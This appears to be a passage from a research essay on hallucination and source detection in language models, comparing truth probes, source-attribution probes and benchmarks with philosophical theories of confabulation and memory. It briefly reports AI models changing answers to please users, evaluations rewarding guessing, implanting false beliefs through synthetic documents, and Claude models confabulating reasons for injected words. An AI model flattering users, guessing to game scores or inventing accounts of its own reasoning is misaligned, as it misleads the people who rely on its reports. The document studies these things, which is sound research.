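Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on small networks. Each training sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the second attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving is

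*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is 1 bit if half the sequences are correct and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. The networks first memorised which attribute belonged to which subject, and much later came to separate true sequences from false ones.

The network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and compares it with the one it has just read. If they match, their contributions largely cancel, leaving smaller activations overall. A later step rescales the activations to a fixed overall size, which amplifies what is left and makes the next prediction more confident. If they don't match, less cancels and the next prediction is less confident.

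This process includes no check against the real world. In the museum example, if most of the training documents gave the opening year as 1911, the network would store 1911 and treat the real year, 1921, as a mismatch.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents written as if a false claim were true, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Linear probes indicated that the model often came to represent the implanted claims much as it represents genuine knowledge. Telling the model in a prompt to accept the claim did not have this effect, and training did not fully succeed with claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Since training did not change the facts about baking, the probes were responding to what the model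 had learned and how well it fitted with the rest of the model's knowledge.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth directions generalize. They trained probes on five kinds of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional) and tested each probe on the other four kinds. In Llama 3.3 70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the rest. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which counts as true within the novel although the journey never happened. A direction that treats this sentence like a true statement about the boiling point of water is better explained as tracking agreement with familiar texts than as tracking correspondence to the world.

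The same probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on two datasets about lying. One contains answers the model changed to please a user. In the other, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers label true statements as lies. A probe that tracked factual truth whatever the prompt said would score close to 0 on those reversed labels, so a score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction disturbs the signal.

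When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it worked on all of them. They conclude that a model contains both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe's failure to transfer between datasets does not prove that no general direction exists. This may explain why an earlier study by Orgad and colleagues, summarised in *Not One Belief*, found that truth signals generalise poorly between datasets. But pushing activations along the general direction slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers, while pushing them along specialised directions raised it. Ying and colleagues suggest that a model may encode general truth without using it to decide what to say.

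Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief. One of their results supports this possibility. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and scored false claims those figures would have accepted, such as the claim that light waves travel through an ether. On a scale where typical false statements average 0 and true ones 1, these claims averaged 0.43. Role-play training had added only 0.05, so outdated beliefs apparently scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before it. People once wrote such claims down as fact, which would help explain their higher scores if the probe responds partly to what appears in text.

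Familiarity also affects where a truth probe's boundary falls. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) took statements that are not true of the real world, relabelled them as true and retrained truth probes on 21 open models. Some statements came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others used invented names. The researchers then counted how many real truths the retrained probes no longer classed as true. The count was generally higher when the relabelled statements were invented than when they came from familiar fiction. If the probes' direction encoded only real-world truth, this difference would have no obvious explanation, since neither set of statements is true of the real world.

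### Reading a statement and writing an answer

The mechanism in Ravfogel and colleagues' networks suggests how truth directions could exist and Cheang and colleagues' results could also hold. A model reading a prepared statement can compare it with what it has stored. But when the model writes the answer itself, it usually writes what it has just retrieved, so the answer matches what is stored whether or not it is true. "Chicago" passes the comparison because the model would check it against the same association that produced it. For Brenda Johnston, the model has no strong association to retrieve, which is easy to detect.

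This explanation is an inference from two separate lines of research. Researchers could test it directly by training a probe on prepared statements and then applying it to associated and unassociated errors.

It also allows for errors that a comparison with memory could catch. Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in which the model had the right fact available but answered from a competing association. In one example, the model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to the All-Stars. It picks Clapton, who belonged to the All-Stars, possibly because it associates him more strongly than Stewart with the record label.

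Tong and colleagues measured how much the preference between two candidate answers changed when they neutralised a single keyword. The average change was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so a strong association with one keyword did not indicate an error. However, pairs of keywords pulled in opposite directions more often for wrong answers (19.3% of cases) than for right ones (13.7%).

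Tong and colleagues built a detector on this finding. It removes the most influential keyword from the question and checks how the answer changes. If the original answer was wrong, the correct one often emerges, whereas if it was correct, the model more often becomes undecided. The detector scored 0.91 on questions where the model had demonstrated knowledge of the relevant facts. Like changing the year in the museum passage, this method alters the input to find out what an answer depends on, but Tong and colleagues score it on correctness.

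### Small models and larger ones

The evidence that detectors respond to recall comes mostly from small open models. Cheang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Brzezinka's largest had 11 billion. The studies by Ying, Sturgeon and Slocum used a model with 70 billion, but they mostly tested prepared statements or claims that researchers had implanted. Model size and method therefore vary together, and larger models may separate associated errors from correct answers more clearly. Brzezinka reports that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict from the question alone whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly, which is one sign that small and large models behave similarly.

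Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed commercial models, but some developers let them see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on these probabilities and the tokens they belong to, using outputs labeled as factual or hallucinated. The tokens matter because a model that splits its probability between "big" and "huge" is less likely to be wrong than one that splits it between "big" and "small". Adding the tokens to the probabilities raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79 on three open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, and from 0.67 to 0.72 on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1.

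This detector responds to a model's alternative answers, which would help it catch an unassociated guess, where probability is spread over several names. It may help less with an associated error, because Cheang and colleagues found that the model's probability is concentrated on a few candidates for both associated errors and correct answers. Goldshtein and colleagues did not sort errors by cause, so their averages could hide the same split between 0.9 and 0.6 seen in LLaMA.

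## True confabulations and faithfully grounded falsehoods

Some of the correct answers that Cheang and colleagues did not sort may be lucky guesses, which are true confabulations because no suitable source produced them. Philosophers of memory call the human version veridical confabulation, and they disagree about what separates it from genuine memory.

### Confabulated memories that are true

Confabulation is a symptom of several brain disorders, including Korsakoff's syndrome. Patients fill gaps in their memory with stories that they sincerely believe are memories. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) describes a patient, SD, who had suffered a severe head injury. When someone asked SD what he had done the day before, he said that he had won a running race and that his prize, a piece of meat, had been put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured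 that knee in a race, so his memory system had apparently combined parts of different events.

Many clinical definitions of confabulation require falsity. Michaelian objects that the same faulty process can produce both true and false stories. Bernecker (2017) agrees in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, and borrows the example of a patient who cannot access the facts of his own life but happens to give his correct age. Under a definition that requires falsity, this answer would not be a confabulation, although the patient made it up.

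Michaelian (2018), in *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, allows that defining confabulations as false may still be good enough for most clinical purposes, because they usually are false. Similarly, truth labels can stand in for source labels when few confabulations happen to be true and the sources are accurate.

### Memories with and without a trace

According to the causal theory of memory, which Martin and Deutscher proposed in 1966, a person remembers an event only if their experience of it helped cause their present memory. It must have done so through a memory trace, a lasting state that the experience left in them.

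Bernecker retells an example from Martin and Deutscher. Kent has a car accident, and a second accident soon afterwards wipes out his memory of the first. A hypnotist then makes him believe he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description fits the first accident. Kent's account is accurate, and he did live through the event. Martin and Deutscher deny that he remembers it, because his experience of the accident contributed nothing to his account.

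Requiring a memory trace also rules out some roundabout causes. In Michaelian's version of the story, a man sees an accident but stores no memory of it. The accident leads to a roadblock, so he takes a different route home and passes the office of a hypnotist, who happens to give him a false memory that matches the accident. The accident is one of the causes of this memory, but the man does not remember the accident.

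Bernecker adds a condition, much like Lewis's for seeing, that the person would not represent the event as they do now if they had not represented it as they did at the time. His example is Jane, who is severely depressed and whose memory turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one. When Jennifer is unfriendly to her, Jane's later memory is accurate, and the encounter caused it. But Jane would have had the same memory if Jennifer had seemed kind, so Bernecker concludes that she does not remember Jennifer's dislike. On his theory, any apparent memory that lacks this dependence is a confabulation.

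Michaelian defends a rival, the simulation theory, which treats remembering as one use of a general capacity to imagine events. People use the same capacity to picture the future and to consider how past events might have gone differently. The system behind it may draw on a trace of the remembered event but doesn't have to. It must be reliable, meaning that it tends to produce mostly accurate representations under normal conditions. A person confabulates when the system works unreliably, whether or not the result is true.

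The theories disagree about whether someone can remember an event that left no memory trace, even if what she seems to remember is accurate. Suppose a woman had lunch with her grandmother every Sunday as a child, and her grandmother nearly always made soup. One of those Sundays left no trace. The woman now seems to remember eating soup that day, and she did eat soup, but the image comes from other Sundays and from her knowledge of her grandmother's habits. On Bernecker's theory this is a confabulation, because she would have the same image if her grandmother had served fish that day. On Michaelian's theory she remembers the lunch, as long as this way of filling in the past is usually accurate.

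| What produced the accurate memory | Causal theory | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| **A trace of the event, used reliably** | Remembering | Remembering |
| **Reliable reconstruction with no trace** | Confabulation | Remembering |
| **Unreliable reconstruction with no trace** | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Bernecker asks how a memory system could be reliable unless something causal connected its outputs to past events. Michaelian replies that most memories do carry information from the event, and that knowledge of other events and of the world in general keeps the rest close to the truth. This explains well enough how the woman could be right about the soup. But her reconstruction would be wrong about exactly those Sundays when her grandmother cooked something else, and she could have remembered those correctly only from a memory trace.

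Bernecker's other objection uses boundary extension, in which people remember more of a scene than they saw. The added surroundings are usually accurate, so he argues that a reliable process can produce confabulations. But earlier in the same paper he lists boundary extension among the processes that can produce an authentic memory, which weakens the example.

The dispute resembles the one about the reality monitor's tag. The causal theory uses source as its criterion, the simulation theory uses reliability, and the clinical definitions use accuracy. However, Michaelian does not extend his view to perception, because he calls perception without causation "utterly mysterious" and finds a theory of perception that drops the causal condition implausible. His arguments therefore give little support to the reliability reading of a perceptual monitor. They apply more naturally to what a language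 model has stored, which is closer to memory.

### The guessed birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday will guess it correctly about once in 365 attempts. That correct guess would still be a confabulation under both theories of memory, because nothing connects it to the person's birth and guessing nearly always gives the wrong date. If answers were labeled only by whether they are true, this guess would be marked "correct", along with the dates the model had learned.

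Ordinary test scores also treat the two kinds of answer alike. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", a model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays scores ten points on average, while a model that always answers "I don't know" scores zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the same 1-in-365 odds to explain why a model that guesses ranks higher on scoreboards. Kalai and colleagues argue that most evaluations reward guessing and that optimising models for them may encourage hallucination.

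A random guess is more likely to be correct when a question has fewer plausible answers. Suppose a model faces 10,000 questions, recalls the right answer to 6,000 and guesses the other 4,000 at random. A detector perfectly separates recalled answers from guesses but has no other information. The last column gives that detector's score on truth labels.

| Question | Lucky guesses | Share of right answers | AUROC on truth labels |
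|---|---|---|---|
| **Birthday (365 options)** | 11 | 0.2% | 0.999 |
| **Multiple choice (4 options)** | 1,000 | 14% | 0.93 |
| **Yes or no (2 options)** | 2,000 | 25% | 0.88 |

If *r* answers are recalled and *l* are lucky guesses, the AUROC is (*r* + *l*/2)/(*r* + *l*), because every recalled answer outranks every false one, while lucky guesses tie with false ones. On birthday questions, the recall detector looks like an almost perfect truth detector. Cheang and colleagues' questions about birth dates and relatives have the same weakness. Yes-or-no questions would separate the two kinds of detector much better.

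Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but mention that another common definition is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They say their lower bound on errors covers both definitions. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays before any further training.

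The bound carries over under the assumption that the training data contain no errors, because a factual error then can't have come from the data. An ungrounded answer can still be true if the model guesses correctly. Under this assumption, ungrounded answers are therefore at least as common as false ones, and the difference is the number of true confabulations. Real training data contain mistakes, so some false answers are grounded too.

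### Between recall and guesswork

Many correct answers probably come from something between recall and a blind guess. A model asked where a little-known chemist called Giulia Rossi was born might say Italy because the name is Italian. That answer is likely to be right, and it has a kind of source in what the model has learned about names. But the model would give the same answer if this chemist had been born in Canada. The causal and simulation theories would disagree about this case for the same reason they disagree about the soup.

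*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests for one such shortcut, a preference for the more famous of two scientists. It measures fame as the average of a scientist's page length, page views and number of external links, each put on a common scale. Models choose between the two scientists and also judge each one separately as true or false, where exactly one should be "true". Some models give both the same verdict, so their separate judgements do not settle the choice. In such cases, models in several settings picked the more famous scientist less than half the time, so a simple preference for fame does not explain their choices.

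Although the study is about hallucinations, its design could also help sort correct answers. A right choice that the model's separate judgements do not support may be a true confabulation, or may come from a shortcut other than fame. To narrow this down, a researcher could ask the same question many times, because a blind guess tends to vary, as DeepSeek's three dates did. The researcher could also substitute another person with similar surface features, such as a second chemist with an Italian name who was born elsewhere. A recalled answer should then change, while one based on the name would stay the same. Neither check is conclusive, since a model can keep repeating one guess and may have no information about the second chemist.

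### Summaries that add true information

Summarisation researchers recognised early that a statement can be true but unsupported, because a summary has an obvious source to check it against. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by different models and one by the journalist. Three annotators marked any text that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained such text. Most of it was new information rather than a distortion of the article, and over 90% of the new information was wrong.

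Maynez and colleagues discuss an article about the candidates for mayor of London that doesn't give the year of the election. A summary by a version of GPT correctly calls it the 2016 election, but the same sentence invents a politician called Zac Goldwin, so a single label for the whole sentence would hide the correct addition. Maynez and colleagues consider additions from background knowledge acceptable if they are factual and improve the summary. Journalists also make such additions, and the models had learned from journalists' summaries.

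Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, extracted 2,838 entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers, from 800 summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model of the time. They labelled each entity by whether the source article supported it and, if not, whether it was true.

| Relation to the article | Entities | Share |
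|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| **Unsupported but true** | 441 | 15.5% |
| **Unsupported and false** | 421 | 14.8% |
| **Distorts the article** | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 unsupported entities, 51% were true. The real share may have been higher, because Cao and colleagues labelled an entity false if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

The gap between 51% and the earlier figure of under 10% may exist because the two teams counted different things and tested different models. According to Cao and colleagues, the earlier annotators often marked a whole summary as hallucinated when it missed the meaning of the article. Maynez and colleagues found that models trained on general text before they learned to summarise had the highest share of true additions, and BART had such training. Both figures describe models that are now several generations old, so neither can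 be used to estimate how often current models add true information.

Not all of these 441 entities are true confabulations. In one case the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". BART could hardly have guessed the first name and the office. It almost certainly recalled them from training, so they have a source, though not the one the researchers designated. Many of the other true additions were probably recalled too. The labels indicate only that the article does not support an entity, so they cannot be used to determine how many of the 441 were recalled, inferred or guessed.

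The dataset is still useful because it has labels for both properties. Cao and colleagues trained one classifier to detect whether the article supports an entity and another to detect whether the entity is true. Both classifiers used the entity's probability with and without the article, and whether the entity appears in the article. For comparison, they tested a rule that uses only whether the entity appears in the article.

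| | Accuracy on support | Accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether the entity appears in the article** | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| **Trained classifiers** | 93.1% | 91.0% |

On this dataset, the simple rule almost matches the classifier on support but falls nearly ten percentage points behind on truth. Most of this gap probably comes from entities like Juncker's title, which are true but missing from the article.

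### Copying a false document

Many chatbots answer from retrieved documents. Software searches a collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Suppose a customer asks how long a kettle's warranty lasts. The company has cut the warranty from two years to one, but its old page is still in the collection. The search finds the old page, and the model replies "two years".

As with the museum passage that gave the wrong opening year, the only mistake is in the page. The truth label "false" and the source label "from the page" are both correct for this answer.

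A truth-targeted probe would have difficulty here, because the model processes an outdated page much as it would a current one, and nothing else in the input bears on the warranty. Unless the model learned the right figure in training, or the page looks old, its activations contain no evidence that the page is wrong. A probe has a better chance when the copied claim conflicts with something the model learned in training, such as the usual temperature for baking a cake. Even then, the probe may detect only that the page disagrees with what the model learned.

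The philosophy of memory has a close parallel. Michaelian imagines someone who has forgotten an event, reads an inaccurate account of it in their own diary, and then believes they remember the event as the diary describes it. He calls this falsidical relearning and counts it as a memory error, because the person contributed none of the content. Bernecker denies that relearning is a memory error. He thinks the person is wrong about the source, because they take the diary's information for a memory.

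The same distinction applies to the kettle example. If the model replies that the page gives two years, its reply is true and comes from the page. If it replies that the warranty lasts two years, its reply still comes from the page but is false. If it claims to know this from its training, it is also wrong about the source.

Bernecker requires a memory to be accurate as well as to have the right source. A person who misperceives an event and stores the mistake faithfully therefore does not remember it, even though the causal connection is unbroken. By his definition, they aren't confabulating either, because what they represent now depends on what they represented then.

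### False notices and false chess codes

The benchmark *HalluWorld* gives models false information together with the evidence against it. One part has 33 levels set in simple grid worlds, with 839 questions about objects, doors, fires and floods. On some levels, a notice-board or signpost contradicts what the model can observe. The benchmark gives priority to observation, so it counts repeating the false notice as a hallucination.

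In another part, each model sees a chess position drawn in text and answers questions about it, such as whether one piece can capture another. In one condition, the model also receives a FEN string, a one-line code for the position, in which two pieces have swapped places. Each condition had about 348 questions. The overall error rates for five of the eighteen model settings were as follows.

| Model | No code | False code |
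|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5, with reasoning** | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| **o3** | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning** | 19.8% | 26.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning** | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| **GLM-5** | 56.9% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.5, the false code raised the number of errors from about 1 to about 14. GLM-5 did better with the false code than without it, mainly because its error rate on one question about legal moves fell from 94% to 38%. A code that misplaces two pieces still gives the correct positions of all the others, and it may be easier for some models to read than a drawn board. The comparison doesn't include a correct code, so it can't separate the harm of false information from the benefit of a second description.

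In the grid worlds, *HalluWorld* reports that models consistently rely on written notices over direct observation. On one level, though, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice and 28.4% of the time with no notice. An accurate notice can therefore cause errors, and a wrong answer given alongside a false notice may not be a copy of it. To count faithfully grounded falsehoods, researchers would need to check which wrong answers match the notice. The benchmark could do this automatically, since its designers set both the true state of the world and the wording of the notice.

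*HalluWorld* also differs from the kettle example in that its grid world gives the model something to check the notice against. With the kettle, the model has only the old page.

### Comparisons with illusion and testimony

Illusions and faithfully grounded falsehoods both have the right source and the wrong content, but an illusion arises in the visual system, while the kettle error was already in the page. Measuring the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't stop them from looking unequal, but a note that the page is out of date may be enough to change the model's answer.

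A stopped clock is a better visual comparison. Someone who glances at one may correctly see that the hands show ten past four and form the false belief that it is ten past four. The visual signal represents only the position of the hands, and does so accurately, so a reality monitor should accept it whether the tag is about source, reliability or accuracy. The nearest thing to an illusion in a language model would be a misreading, which may depend on the input but isn't faithful to it, as when a model is shown a correctly drawn chessboard and reports a bishop where there is a rook.

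False testimony comes closer to the kettle example. Suppose a traveller asks a local when the last bus leaves, gets an honest but outdated answer and repeats it to a friend. The traveller heard the answer correctly and passed it on accurately, so the error came from the local's outdated information. There is no reason for the traveller's reality monitor to reject the sound of the local's voice, which was real even though the answer was wrong.

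People can usually tell testimony from observation, however. The traveller knows that they heard the time from someone rather than seeing the bus leave, and can ask how that person knows or remember that the person has been wrong before. In *HalluWorld*, both the notice and the "direct observation" reach the model as text in the same input. The model has to tell them apart by wording and format, and the designers chose the rule that observation takes priority. A model that prefers the notice is therefore not quite like a person who trusts a stranger over what they saw themselves.

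Accepting testimony also normally changes what the hearer believes. The traveller will probably still believe the wrong bus time the next day. A model that copies a claim from a page does not change its weights. It may also be following an instruction to answer from the page without treating the claim as true, so its answer alone does not show that it believed the claim.

### How the detectors score each case

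In the table, "accept" means that a perfect detector would pass the memory or answer, and "flag" means that it would mark it as a problem. Where the source detector has two entries, the result depends on what counts as a suitable source.

| Case | Truth detector | Source detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Kent's hypnotic account of his real accident** | Accept | Flag |
| **Soup correctly "remembered" without a trace** | Accept | Flag if the source must be that lunch; accept if similar lunches count |
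| **A birthday guessed correctly** | Accept | Flag |
| **Juncker's title, missing from the article** | Accept | Flag if only the article counts; accept if training counts |
| **The warranty copied from an old page** | Flag | Accept |
| **An event "remembered" from a false diary entry** | Flag | Flag if the source must be the event; accept if the diary counts |
| **A false notice repeated in a grid world** | Flag | Flag if the source must be observation; accept if the notice counts |

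## Classifiers that detect source, and what counts as the world for a language model

Engineers who train a source-targeted detector have to decide what counts as a source before they can label data. A common choice is to distinguish between answers that a model takes from a supplied text and answers that it recalls from training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) illustrate the need for this distinction with an airline chatbot that invents a refund rule, based on a real case involving Air Canada. If the airline had known that the answer came from the model's memory and not from its policy documents, it could have checked the rule before a customer relied on it.

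### One source at a time

Brink and colleagues built their training data so that the model could find each answer in only one place. They took passages from about 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked out names, such as those of people or towns. They then asked the model for each name in three ways without showing it the passage, and counted the name as known if any attempt produced it.

For a known name, a second language model deleted every mention of it from the passage and added an unfinished sentence, such as "The town is called", so the model under study had to complete the sentence from memory. For an unknown name, the passage kept the name, so the model could complete the sentence only by reading. The second model deleted a different name from these passages, because otherwise a probe could have learned to detect deletions. The procedure produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for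 each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Knowing whether a name is correct would help little in predicting these labels, because a name the model recalls correctly and a name it copies from Wikipedia are normally both right.

The researchers report their results as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on activations at the end of the name, and 0.92 to 0.93 on activations at the first token of the answer. Classifiers that used only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone predicted the labels better than chance but far from perfectly.

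Without further training, a simple probe also classified 92% to 99% of answers correctly on two other sets of questions, one with passages and one without.

### Familiarity and repetition

In the training data, all answers from memory concern names familiar to the model, and all answers from a passage concern unfamiliar names. A probe could therefore do well by detecting familiarity, as some truth probes seem to do. It could also do well by detecting whether the input contains a relevant passage, or whether the answer repeats a word from the input.

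Brink and colleagues tested for these shortcuts with questions the model could already answer. When they added an irrelevant passage, the probe still classed 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it was not just detecting the presence of a passage. When they added a passage that contained the answer, the probe classed 87.1% as coming from the passage, whereas a probe that detected only familiarity would have classed those answers as coming from memory. But either source could have supplied them, and no independent check shows which one did, so the 87.1% figure does not measure the probe's accuracy.

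Repetition was a bigger problem. In one test, the right answer appeared word for word in a passage about something else. The simple probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing. The probes apparently detect, in part, whether the answer shares words with the input.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

An earlier method used disagreements between the prompt and the model's memory. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, first had a model complete a factual statement, such as one about Elvis Presley's citizenship. They then put a contradictory claim in the prompt, such as that Presley was a citizen of Japan, and had the model complete the statement again. To make sure the model had not learned the planted claim in training, they chose answers to which it assigned very low probability.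 They labelled the source as the prompt if the model repeated the planted answer and as memory if it kept its original answer, and they discarded all other cases.

This resembles the test of changing the year in the museum passage, and it gives better evidence of cause than a comparison of texts would, because the model would almost certainly not have said "Japan" without the prompt. The best probe predicted the source correctly 87% of the time on kinds of fact that its training had not included, against 50% for guessing. Control probes trained on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, did no better than chance.

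The drawback is that truth and source are correlated again. Whenever the model's original answer is right, the planted answer is false, so a probe could appear to detect source when it has only learned to predict false answers. Tighidet and colleagues reduce this problem slightly by keeping cases in which the model had learned something false, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and counting them as memory too, since they are interested only in what the model has learned. Brink and colleagues raise the related objection that these prompts mix the question of source with that of how a model resolves a conflict.

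Brink and colleagues also ran their own probe on such conflicts without retraining it. It scored 0.77 to 0.81 on three models, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for probes of the earlier kind. Most planted answers are false but faithfully grounded. The probe had learned from examples in which both kinds of answer were normally true, yet it sorted most of the conflict cases by source. This is good evidence that a probe can respond to source when truth varies. However, the probe was less accurate here than on its own test data, and its performance differed greatly between kinds of fact.

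### The right source and a wrong answer

An answer's source is also some evidence of whether the answer is correct. Brink and colleagues gave the model irrelevant passages for questions it could answer from memory, and relevant passages for questions it could not. They then compared the probe's classification of each answer's source with whether the answer was correct.

Errors rose by up to about 70% when the model drew on the irrelevant passage instead of its memory, but by only about 30% when it drew on its memory instead of a passage it needed. These are relative increases, so if 20% of the answers from the right source were wrong, a 70% increase would mean that 34% of the answers from the wrong source were wrong.

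Many answers that came from the right source were still incorrect. The automatic grading probably overcounts them a little, since it can reject "smaller" when the expected answer is "smaller houses". But a model can also misread a passage or recall something false, and a detector that identifies only the source has no basis for flagging either error.

### Guesses have no label of their own

Both groups of researchers divide answers into those from memory and those from the prompt. A guess fits neither description, but in practice it would probably count as memory, because it comes from the model's weights and doesn't appear in the prompt. In Brink and colleagues' procedure, one lucky guess in three attempts would be enough for a name to count as known.

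The same problem affects studies of longer answers. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 short factual sentences about a topic and asked them to write about it. They split each response into single claims and counted a claim as contextual if the supplied sentences entailed it and parametric otherwise. With 30 or more sentences, about two-thirds of the claims were contextual on average.

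In one example, the supplied sentences describe the Boeing 717 as a twin-engine jet, and GPT-4o adds that it can carry up to 117 passengers. Tao and colleagues count the seating figure as parametric and check the accuracy of such claims separately. This separation is useful, but a correct figure that the model had made up would get the same labels as one it had learned.

The contextual label doesn't show that the supplied sentences caused a claim either. A model that writes that the 717 has two engines may have learned this in training. When the models answered without any supplied sentences, their answers overlapped heavily with the Wikipedia material, so many of the claims labeled contextual could have come from memory.

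The existing probes have therefore been tested on only one of the two cases where source and correctness disagree. They can detect that a false answer came from the prompt, but nobody has shown that they can distinguish a confabulation that happens to be true from a recalled fact. To test this, researchers would need a third label for guesses, which Cheang and colleagues' blocking test could help to assign.

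### Who produced the word

Another kind of source test relies on the model's own reports. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a human memory experiment to test six open models. In some trials the model received two related words and repeated the second. In others it received one word and supplied the second itself. It then reported whether the second word was external or internal, and how confident it was. A single word is neither true nor false, so only its source matters here.

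When the question came straight after the word, every model identified its own words correctly 100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the word still being in the immediate context. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% to 100%, depending on the model and on how the task was divided into turns. Many of the mistakes began when the model failed to repeat the supplied word, which happened on 63% of trials for the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, in one version of the task. If a model has replaced the user's word with one of its own, "internal" is a reasonable label for it.

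In a second experiment, the models worked through all the word pairs before answering the questions about source in the same conversation. Their average accuracy fell to 47.6% on their own words and 66.4% on supplied words. A model that always answered "external" would score 0% on its own words and 100% on supplied words, so the two figures have to be read together. Their average is 57%, only a little better than guessing.

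Some models had a strong bias of this kind. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B got all its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Most models could barely tell the two sources apart, with a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 0. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which had a *d*′ of about 2 in the shorter conversations, equivalent to roughly 84% correct for a model without bias.

| Average accuracy after a delay | Own words | Supplied words |
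|---|---|---|
| **Without feedback** | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| **With feedback** | 56.7% | 56.5% |

Telling the models whether each answer was right removed most of the bias but did not make them much more accurate overall. With feedback, the smallest Gemma model began to reverse its answers, calling its own words external and supplied words internal. The models' confidence was hardly related to whether their answers were right, and the same was true of people's confidence ratings in the grating experiments.

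The delay differs somewhat from a delay in human memory, because a person has to store the words, whereas a model can in principle look back at the earlier turns, which show who wrote what. Ranjan and colleagues left the models' maximum input length at the software's default, so the longer conversations may not always have fitted, in which case some of the failures would be due to missing text. They also tested only two families of open models, so larger commercial ones may do better.

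### Words inserted into a model's reply

Researchers can also study how a model judges whether it wrote something. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran several such experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The newest model he tested was Claude Opus 4.1.

In the experiment closest to reality monitoring, the model reads a sentence and has to name a word that comes to mind. The researcher writes the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models typically answer that it was an accident, which is correct.

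Lindsey then altered what the model could use as evidence, using a technique called concept injection. He recorded the activations that a request about bread produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence. When he injected "bread" before the inserted reply, the model more often answered that it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many of the other models.

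The results suggest that these models check whether they wrote a word in their reply by comparing it with what their earlier activations had prepared them to say. When Lindsey created a match artificially, the model treated a word from outside as its own. Perky's participants made a similar mistake when they took real images for imagined ones.

In a more direct test, Lindsey told models that he might inject a concept and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

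Lindsey also checked whether an injected concept looks like text to the model. He injected a concept while the model read a sentence, and asked it either for the word it was thinking about or for an exact copy of the sentence. All the models did both well above chance. This shows that the injected concept had not overwritten the text, but not that the model had tagged one as internal and the other as external, because each question already told it which kind of information to find. Lindsey suggests that the two questions may draw on different parts of the model's attention mechanism.

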